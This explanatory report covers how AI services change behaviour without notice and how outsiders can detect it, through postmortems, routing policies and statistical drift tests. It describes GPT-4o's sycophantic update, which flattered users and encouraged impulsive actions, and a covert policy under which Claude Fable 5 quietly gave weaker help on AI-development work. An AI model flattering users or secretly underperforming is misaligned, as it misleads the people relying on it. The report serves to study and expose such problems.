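# Notice and consent when AI services change their behavior silently

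## What is a silent behavioral change in an AI service?

Chatbots, coding agents and other AI services run on the provider's computers, so the provider can alter them at any time without changing their names. Suppose a subscriber to OpenAI's ChatGPT chose the model GPT-5.2 Thinking at its "Extended" setting and asked it the same hard question on January 5 and again on February 2, 2026. The second answer could easily have been worse, because on January 10 OpenAI had cut the time the model spent thinking at that setting.

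The subscriber could not have learned of this from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company's running list of changes to the models in ChatGPT, which has no entry dated January 10. In a February 4 entry, OpenAI explained that it had deliberately lowered thinking time at the "Standard" and "Light" settings after observing that users preferred faster responses. It had also lowered thinking time at "Extended" by mistake, and it restored that setting the same day, twenty-five days after the cut.

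A change in what users get from an AI service is silent if the provider has not publicly tied it to a version and a date. The opposite of a silent change is a release, an update that the provider names, dates and announces.

### The layers of a deployed service

What users call "the model" is a system of several parts. The weights, billions of numbers produced by training, turn an input into an output. Storing them at lower numerical precision (quantization) makes the model cheaper to run but can alter its answers. The provider places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input. Safety classifiers screen inputs and outputs. Retrieval adds documents or search results to the input, and tools let the model do things such as run code. Routing sends each request to one of several models or configurations, often without the user choosing, and reasoning effort sets how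 much computation the model spends before it answers. The interface is an app for most people and an API for developers, which lets their own software call the model.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to this stack into three layers. The model layer covers quantization and new weights, whether from further training or from distillation (training one model to imitate another). The system layer covers system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing, computation budgets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and its API, and switching models mid-session.

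Nearly all of this can change while the public name stays the same. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. In May it removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant. When paying subscribers reach their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a smaller model takes over, which they cannot select from the menu. OpenAI's *Changelog* for API developers has a February 3 entry on a serving system that made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights, and a March 13 entry on a bug fix in GPT-5.4's image encoder. (The encoder, which converts a picture into numbers the model can use, is arguably part of the model itself, so the layers are not strictly separate.) *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes a change at the classifier level, Anthropic's redeployment of Claude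 Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and the same weights.

The companies documented all of these changes, so they are not silent. But they show how much a provider could alter silently, either deliberately or without noticing.

### Snapshots and aliases

Developers can get some protection from silent changes by calling a snapshot, a fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An alias is a stable name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. The alias `deepseek-chat`, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stayed the same for nineteen months while, by Abraham and Bucknall's count, the model behind it went through ten documented releases. OpenAI openly states that it regularly repoints its alias `chat-latest` to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and it recommends a different model for production work.

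You can't tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is a snapshot. A name with a version number can also later start pointing to a different model. Facchini reports that Google has sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` since October 8, 2026.

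Even a true snapshot doesn't fix everything that affects a model's behavior. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but it excludes the serving infrastructure, which it says includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word). It expects infrastructure changes to cause only occasional, minor differences, and it tells customers who notice unexpected behavior on a previously stable identifier that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

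Facchini uses "product drift" for cases where an identifier now leads to a different model or to none, and "version drift" for cases where the model is the same but the provider delivers it differently. In the documents of six firms, Facchini found dates for product drift but generally not for version drift, though the Fable 5 filter was an exception. Chatbot subscribers are worse off than developers with both kinds of drift. They pick from a menu of family names, and none of the seven chatbot providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored discloses which snapshot a name refers to.

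### What makes a change silent, and what makes it material

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update in two slightly different ways. In their main text, it is a change that "materially affects user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". In their working definition for scoring, it is a behavioral or system change that no disclosure links to a specific named version and an effective date.

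A provider that posts "we have improved response quality" with no date or model name has disclosed something, so the post might pass under the main text. It fails the working definition because nobody can match it to what they saw. An unannounced tweak too small for anyone to notice gets the opposite result. The working definition is easier to apply from outside, because anyone can check for a name and a date, but it also includes trivial changes. Whether a change is silent and whether it matters are therefore best treated as separate questions.

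The second question is whether the change is material. In law, a fact is generally material if it would be likely to affect a reasonable person's decision, though the wording varies by statute. For an AI service, the decision is whether to buy it, keep it or rely on it. Materiality does not depend on the amount of engineering work involved. Lowering one setting may be material to people who pay specifically for longer thinking, while rebuilding the serving system to give the same answers faster may be immaterial to most buyers.

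In the philosophy of technology, *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the word in a related sense. It calls a change "materially relevant" when it is significant enough, in a particular context of use, to matter for justified reliance on the system. Users learn over time when to trust a system and where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong without their noticing. A clinician and a casual user of the same model have learned different things about it, so the same update may be materially relevant to only one of them. The legal test, with its single reasonable person, handles such differences less easily, although a court can ask what was reasonable for a clinician. Ferrario and Hatherley do not think providers should disclose every update, because that would overwhelm users with information of little use.

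### Three kinds of silent change

Silent changes differ in what the provider knew and decided, and the law may well treat them differently for that reason.

Some silent behavioral changes are deliberate updates that the provider did not announce. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. It began to reverse the update on April 28. The update was intentional, although the sycophancy was not. It combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because OpenAI shipped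 them together on a known date, one can still trace the sycophancy to a single update.

OpenAI then promised to communicate about updates to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not". In January 2026 it deliberately cut thinking time for the Standard and Light settings but did not list the change until February, which seems to conflict with that promise. One could argue that the promise did not cover this change, but only because it was about models and the thinking-time setting is in the system layer.

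The cut to Extended thinking on the same day was accidental, and a provider cannot give advance notice of a mistake it has not noticed. One can still ask how soon the provider should have found the mistake, whether it told users afterwards, and whether it gave them what they had paid for in the meantime.

The remaining kind is the unattributed change, a shift in behavior that no single release introduced. It may come from several overlapping changes, as it did in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or from changes in the inputs, the load or the connected data. Facchini's experiment shows what such a shift looks like from outside. A language model played a venture investor and decided how much to invest in a startup, given the same pitch with different founder names and universities. Facchini ran the test on a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later,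 using byte-identical prompts. In the first run, founders with French names received 0.30 standard deviations more than White American founders, but in the second run the difference was gone. The advantage of an elite university shrank from 0.47 to 0.37.

A joint test of nine such effects gives p = 0.005, which is evidence of a change in the overall pattern, but no single effect survives the strictest correction for multiple testing. The 2025 log did not record which model answered, so the model's identity is inferred from the code that made the calls. No provider document that Facchini examined reports an event that would explain the shift. OpenAI does acknowledge that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can affect the output of an unchanged model, so the cause may be one or more such events, or a deliberate substitution. Outsiders cannot tell an unattributed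 change from a deliberate one that the provider did not disclose, though the provider may be able to if it kept good enough records.

### Random variation is not a change

An AI service can answer the same request well once and poorly the next time without having changed. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the service usually draws from them at random. If an unchanged service answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a user who asks twice will see a right answer followed by a wrong one in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2). A worse answer therefore does not by itself show that the service has changed, which is true only if the 80% rate has changed.

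This is why Facchini made 5,400 calls per run and repeated the GPT-4.1 test after five weeks. The elite-university advantage moved only from 0.37 to 0.38 in those five weeks, which makes its fall of 0.10 over the preceding year hard to dismiss as noise. The advantage of female founders moved about as much in five weeks as it had in a year, so its one-year change doesn't show that the model's behavior changed. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the elite-university advantage halved in five weeks, but it had varied almost as much between the two halves of a single run, which Facchini interprets as instability in the model rather than drift.

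Two users can get different answers on the same day without the service having changed over time. Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish variation across time from variation between copies of what appears to be the same system. For example, the hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b at a disclosed four-bit precision, while Abraham and Bucknall found that its competitor Groq does not disclose the precision it uses. Customers of the two companies may get different answers from nominally the same model without either company having changed anything. The distinction is less clear when a provider moves users between copies. Before a launch, OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users, and the service has changed for those users even if it stays the same for everyone else.

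### From notice to consent

Notice means telling users about a change, before or after it takes effect. Consent means users agree to the change. They may agree expressly, or the provider may infer agreement from their continued use after notice. There are several steps between silence and full consent, and each requires more of the provider than the last.

The weakest form of notice is a public log, such as OpenAI's two lists. A log takes little effort to keep and leaves a dated record, but it informs only the people who check it.

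An individual message goes to the people a change affects. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for removal, records that on June 2, 2026, the company notified developers using its older image models that it would withdraw those models. Such messages are less established for routing, where a service sends users to a different model. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, what appears to be a company statement says that OpenAI was rerouting some users of Codex, its coding agent, after certain security checks. It planned to notify those users but had not yet added the notifications.

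Advance notice with a right to leave gives users time to act. The image-model developers had six months. In ChatGPT, OpenAI gave users of o3 90 days and users of GPT-4.5 only 30. This is the first case in which consent can be inferred, since users who stay have arguably accepted the change. How much that acceptance counts depends on whether they could practically leave, and a firm that has built its software around one model may not find a comparable alternative within a month.

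An option to keep the old version lets users refuse the change without giving up the service. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model in the API, so developers could keep using it but subscribers could not. Such options tend to be temporary. After May 2026, paying users could still use canvas through older models, until OpenAI retired those too.

With opt-in, a change reaches only the users who ask for it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned to offer an opt-in test phase before some launches for users who wanted to give feedback. Its usual practice is closer to the opposite. For example, when it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on the successor models.

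A provider that plans a change can take all five steps. A provider that discovers a fault can only log it and write to the people affected afterward, while repairing it. When a change is unattributed, the provider has nothing to announce until someone has measured the shift.

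## How can behavior change when no single release changed it?

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Some found it less intelligent, some found it forgetful, and others saw their usage limits drain too fast. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model in its April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The changes started and ended on different dates and affected different sets of users.

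### Overlapping changes in Claude Code

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface looked frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown that medium effort was much faster on most tasks but slightly less intelligent, and the company accepted that tradeoff. It restored the high default on April 7, after users said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and turn it down for simple tasks.

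The March 26 change was meant to reduce the text sent when a user came back after more than an hour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent text, which makes the next request cheaper, and empties the cache after a period of inactivity. Since the cache would already be empty after an hour, the engineers decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point. Because of a bug, the program dropped it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why. Each deletion also made the next request miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users hit their limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

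On April 16 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

The effort and caching changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the length limit affected those two models and Opus 4.7. None of the changes affected the API. Someone who had set the effort to high by hand and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing before April 16. Someone who kept the default and often returned to old sessions got less thinking from March 4 and also began losing reasoning on March 26. The thinking came back on April 7 and the reasoning on April 10, but the length limit arrived six days later. The two users' problems began on different dates, and their combined complaints looked to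 Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation".

Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss from the effort change, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. The caching bug, however, got past human and automated code review, several layers of software tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displays thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It describes sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) estimates in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he spends more time prompting in such sessions than in fresh ones.

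The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This is the postmortem's only figure for lost quality, and it covers only the length limit, which lasted four days. Outside estimates are far higher. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) repeats a claim by the head of the security firm TrustedSec that his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality, but gives little detail on how they measured it.

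The three changes may not explain everything, and nobody outside Anthropic can settle whether they do. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code after reading less of it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats her findings as a close match for Anthropic's three causes. But the shift she found began in late February, before any of them. Earlier that month, Anthropic had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo was probably misreading part of her data, because Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning.

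### Was the effort change silent?

Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Anthropic had "quietly" made the change. The AI Equilibrium newsletter issue *The Shifting Specification* called it one of "two silent changes" and said that neither had appeared in the regular release notes.

The newsletter is wrong about the effort setting. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the version's release note, which lists the new default first and explains how to change it back. Anthropic also explained its reasons in a dialog inside the product. The change was therefore tied to a version and a date, and it was not silent in the sense used here.

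The critics do have a case about the quality of the notice. Anthropic presented medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", which gave programmers little reason to expect worse code. The note mentions only Opus 4.6 and only Max and Team subscribers, while the postmortem lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected too. Nolan reported that in mid-April, Pro subscribers using the desktop app or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could not change the default.

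Most users kept medium effort, even after Anthropic added notices at startup and a selector beside the input box. This is weak evidence that they accepted the change, because people tend to leave defaults alone, and a user who thinks the model has become stupid may not suspect a setting. Anthropic did not treat it as decisive either, since it reversed the change.

The length limit is a much better example of a silent change. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code has entries for every day from April 13 to April 18, detailed enough to include a fix to a character counter that overcounted emoji, but none mentions the limit. Users learned of it from the postmortem, three days after it was removed. According to Nolan, the company had until then implied first that nothing was wrong and later that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and some users said they felt "gaslit".

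### Faults in serving infrastructure

Two of the three Claude Code changes did what Anthropic's engineers intended, though the results disappointed them. Behavior can also change without anyone deciding to change it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes an earlier postmortem on three faults that overlapped in August and early September 2025. One was an error in routing requests by context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Some misconfigured servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and of Sonnet 4 for nine. For almost two weeks, a latent bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, disrupted the selection of likely next words in Haiku 3.5.

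Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip, and the symptoms of the faults and how often they occurred varied with the hardware. Two customers could have sent the same request in the same minute and received answers of different quality, depending on which machines handled it.

Users got a notice only after the fixes were in. According to the notice, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected between August 5 and September 4, with more impact from August 29. That wording is compatible with 16% of requests being affected in one bad hour, but it would have given a customer whose important job ran in that hour a poor idea of the damage.

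After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places. Seven months later, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. However, unlike the 2025 faults, which were in the serving infrastructure and reached API customers, the 2026 problem was in the product built on top, so a test of the servers would not have caught it.

### Small changes that add up

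Anthropic ended both investigations with a short list of causes, but OpenAI did not when it investigated its coding agent, Codex. Complaints had risen around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025, and in late October a group of engineers spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written with the Codex team, reported no large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team believed the cause was "a combination of shifts in behavior over time", together with some smaller faults.

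Some of the problems they found were ordinary. Certain older hardware performed slightly worse, so they took it out of service. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the code that limits which words the model can choose made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

Other shifts came partly from users. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it and start again from the summary, a process called compaction. Performance fell with each compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it. People were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, while simple setups did better in the team's tests. An agent can get worse on average without any change to its code because people use it differently.

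The team also tested two months of prompt changes and found no harm in them. It reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API that Codex runs on and found two stray newline characters in the model's input, which made no difference. The engineers removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on for some or all users, and planned to remove 80 more. Even ten independent switches allow 1,024 configurations (2¹⁰), so nobody can test every version of the service users might get.

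The team reached this conclusion largely by ruling out other causes. It quantified only the language-switching bug, so readers cannot check whether the shifts add up to what users felt. There may have been little overall decline, since the team's product metrics had shown no immediate sign of one and more people were using Codex, which by itself produces more complaints.

OpenAI's thinking-time settings are a simpler example of how changes add up. OpenAI cut thinking time on January 10, 2026, then made "another small reduction" to the Standard setting on February 3. Someone comparing February with December would have noticed the combined effect of both cuts. OpenAI didn't say how large either one was.

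### Load, live data, memory and experiments

Many users suspect that providers quietly serve a worse model when their computers are busy. Anthropic has a plausible motive, since the company told Fortune, as Nolan reported, that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours". But it has repeatedly denied the charge, and its 2025 postmortem, quoted by InfoQ, rules out lowering quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It openly tightens usage limits at peak hours, which reduces how much people get but not how good it is. The shortage of computing power is documented, but a drop in quality under load is only suspected. The denials cover deliberate reductions and would not exclude a side effect, for example if heavy traffic pushed more requests onto machines that happened to perform worse.

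Live retrieval can change answers. If a chatbot searches the web before it replies, the same question can get a different answer in June than in March because other pages have moved to the top of the results. Usually that is what the user wants. It is less clear whether retrieval has caused any of the declines in quality that users complain about. Tibo and the Codex team tested web search as a possible cause and concluded that it had not contributed.

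Stored memory can change a chatbot's behavior toward an individual user even if the provider changes nothing. The chatbot keeps notes on the user and adds them to later conversations, so the model's input changes as the notes do. OpenAI has seen cases in which memory made ChatGPT's sycophancy worse, but it has no evidence of a general effect.

In an A/B test, a provider gives some users a different version and compares the results. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small group of ChatGPT users before rolling it out in April 2025, and the results suggested that they liked it. Providers can also test terms of sale. In April 2026, some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page saw Claude Code marked as unavailable on the $20 plan, and the company's head of growth later said this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups. Users who compare notes online during such a test can give conflicting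 reports that are all accurate, because they saw different versions.

### The GPT-4o update and OpenAI's promise

Like the Claude Code changes, the adjustments in the sycophantic GPT-4o update caused harm only in combination. In training, a model receives scores, called reward signals, for its responses. OpenAI believes that the adjustments together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

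The evaluations of the combined model looked good too. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it decided to rely on the evaluation results.

Because the adjustments shipped together, though, the remedy was simple. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anthropic started investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March and fixed the last fault on April 20. OpenAI was faster partly because flattery is easier to notice than a lapse in reasoning, but also because it had a single earlier version to restore.

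OpenAI promised afterwards to communicate about updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, but it has not always done so. Its release notes cover some very small changes, such as a March 2026 update that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". But on June 6, 2025, five weeks after the promise, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of the model o4-mini that it had deployed less than a week before. The notes have no entry for that deployment, though the promise plainly covered it, since a new snapshot is a model update. Users might never have heard of the snapshot if the automated monitoring had not detected a rise in flagged content.

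OpenAI also promised to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. It did so for a voice update in June 2025, warning of occasional drops in audio quality. The 2026 entries for the Instant models describe improvements, and the only drawback they list is the loss of canvas. OpenAI has kept the promise more often than not, but the notes show only the lapses that the company later chose to record, so the true number may be higher.

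### Routing

Routing messages between models can change behavior from one message to the next, even when every model stays the same. In September 2025, subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was sometimes answering with a model they had not picked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had described such switching in a blog post that month as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed a broader test. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley wrote that the system might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It would switch message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

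Users were therefore told that switching could happen, but they could find out about a particular switch only if they already suspected it. They could not turn switching off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who called the model menu "UI theater". On October 3, OpenAI announced that it would send these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, so the destination had changed within weeks.

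Anthropic told users more about most of the routing in Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, which the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), app users see which model handled the request. The main API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, but developers who opt in to automatic fallback can see it recorded in the response. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that fallback occurs in under 5% of sessions.

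The loss can be substantial. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable answered itself and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap is only a rough measure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score falls from 93% to 56% if refusals count as failures.

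Anthropic originally chose to conceal its safeguard for one subject, frontier AI development. When a user asked for help with work such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic deliberately reduced its effectiveness and gave the user no sign of this. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, found the policy in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, which estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers called it "secret sabotage". Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Under the revised system card of June 11, such requests fall back to Opus, like those on the other subjects.

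This change was not strictly silent, because Anthropic had published the rule on launch day in a document about a named model. But a public rule gives little protection if nobody can tell when the provider applies it. Even a researcher who had read every page could not have told whether a bad answer had been weakened under the rule or was simply a mistake.

A similar problem may occur on a smaller scale in Claude Code. Reddit users quoted by InfoQ reported that it hands parts of a job to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. One warned that in an automated pipeline, the damage may not show until three tasks later. Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss these handoffs to Haiku.

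The boundary between models can also move. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted Fable's safety interventions again when it released version 5.1 in September 2026. After such an adjustment, the stronger model may answer a question that used to go to the weaker one, or the reverse. If each answer is labeled, users can at least tell that this has happened.

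## How can an outsider tell that a service has changed?

When a provider neither announces a change nor labels its answers, outsiders can judge only by the answers. Even an unchanged service gives varying answers to the same prompt, so outsiders have to compare samples. They can send a set of prompts on one date, send the same set later, and test whether the two batches of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

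### The question as a statistical test

For any prompt, a service has some probability of giving each possible answer. Call these probabilities P on the first date and Q on the second. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so that for every prompt

P(answer | prompt) = Q(answer | prompt)

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare two samples of outputs to test the null hypothesis that the service has not changed. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one between the samples if the null hypothesis is true. Testers often reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, so they expect a false alarm in one of every 20 tests of an unchanged service. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a change of a given size. If a test with little power finds no change, the result is only weak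 evidence that the service has not changed.

In the best-known early comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. These were openly different versions, so the comparison shows how far two releases can differ, but not whether a provider had silently altered one of them.

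### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the service turns the scores into probabilities. For token i with score zᵢ, the formula is

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is a setting that many APIs let developers choose. A low temperature gives nearly all the probability to the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it across more tokens. Each token depends on the ones drawn before it, so one unusual draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

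At temperature zero, the service always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers. They often don't, because computers round after every addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's shape affects the order in which the chips add numbers. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting difference in the last digit can change which token is chosen when the top two scores are very close.

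Batch size depends on how busy the server is. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason nearly all AI services' outputs vary at temperature zero. Rounding also shifts token probabilities at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In principle, then, a difference between a sample taken at midnight and one taken at noon could be due only to a change in how busy the server was.

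Agents also vary for other reasons, which *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) separates by layer. For example, a database may have new rows, or a tool may time out and send the agent down another path. Testers can replay recorded tool results if they care only about the model, but to find out what users get, they have to leave this variation in and collect more samples.

### Why an ordinary user cannot establish a small decline

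Suppose a programmer counts how often a coding agent's work passes a set of checks, and the true pass rate falls from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level, the number of independent trials the programmer needs on each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the size of the decline. The programmer needs 2,940 trials before the change and another 2,940 after it, and each set takes 147 days at 20 tasks a day. With only 100 trials on each version, the chance of detecting the decline is about 8%.

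Because the formula squares the decline, large drops are much easier to establish. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes only about 80 trials per version. Users can therefore be right about a large drop, but an ordinary user cannot establish a three-point decline from experience. Detection is even harder in practice because people's tasks change from month to month and nobody scores them consistently.

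Asking both versions the same questions makes a change easier to detect. Suppose the service always gets 60 of 100 questions right and has an even chance on the other 40. Its pass rate is 80%, but only the 40 hard questions add noise. If the whole decline falls on them, about 1,725 trials per version are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results can therefore add a lot of statistical power.

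Before treating any difference as real, a tester should also compare the service with itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and likens it to weighing the same object twice on a laboratory scale. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did something similar and, by Kaplan's account, found that answers from the same version disagreed in 2.8% of cases in one measurement and 7.0% in another. Kaplan also wants testers who find no drift to state how large a change they could have missed, which published studies of deployed models have not done.

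### Log-probability tracking

Cheaper tests look for shifts in a model's output probabilities instead of measuring quality. Most changes to a model alter all its weights, which shifts these probabilities slightly even on prompts unrelated to the purpose of the change, so a tester can check for a shift with any prompt.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) looks for changes in a service by sending it a single letter, "x", and examining the response. Along with the chosen token, some APIs return the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. A token with a 50% probability has a log probability of about −0.69. A request for one token of output therefore returns between five and 20 numbers, which contain far more information than the token itself.

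The numbers fluctuate from one request to the next, so the tester repeats the request, for example 10 times, and averages each token's log probability. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester fills the gap with the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher. After collecting a second sample in the same way, the tester calculates the distance between the two:

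S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens across both samples, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second sample. If three tokens average −0.4, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first sample and −0.5, −1.3 and −3.2 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.2.

Whether 0.2 is large depends on how noisy the service is, so the tester runs a permutation test. The tester pools all the responses, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If the service has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the real S should be typical of the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real value, so 3 shuffles out of 1,000 would give p = 0.003.

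Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They scored it by the probability that it rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues. The margins of error for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the questions may be nearly as good overall. But a year of hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing, compared with $0.14 for log-probability tracking. Log-probability tracking could detect even a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training on one example. All three methods did poorly at detecting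 LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

### What four months of monitoring found

The low cost let the team query 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. The team compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the next 24 and, instead of using the permutation p-value, flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This rule avoids false alarms on noisy endpoints, but it presumably misses many small changes.

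The team flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. Such models made up most of the sample, but this explains only part of the difference. The seven companies serving open-weight models had about one flagged change per endpoint per year, compared with about one per endpoint every four years for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together. This is a problem for users who chose an open-weight model for its stability, because the company running it can change how it serves the model even though the published weights stay the same.

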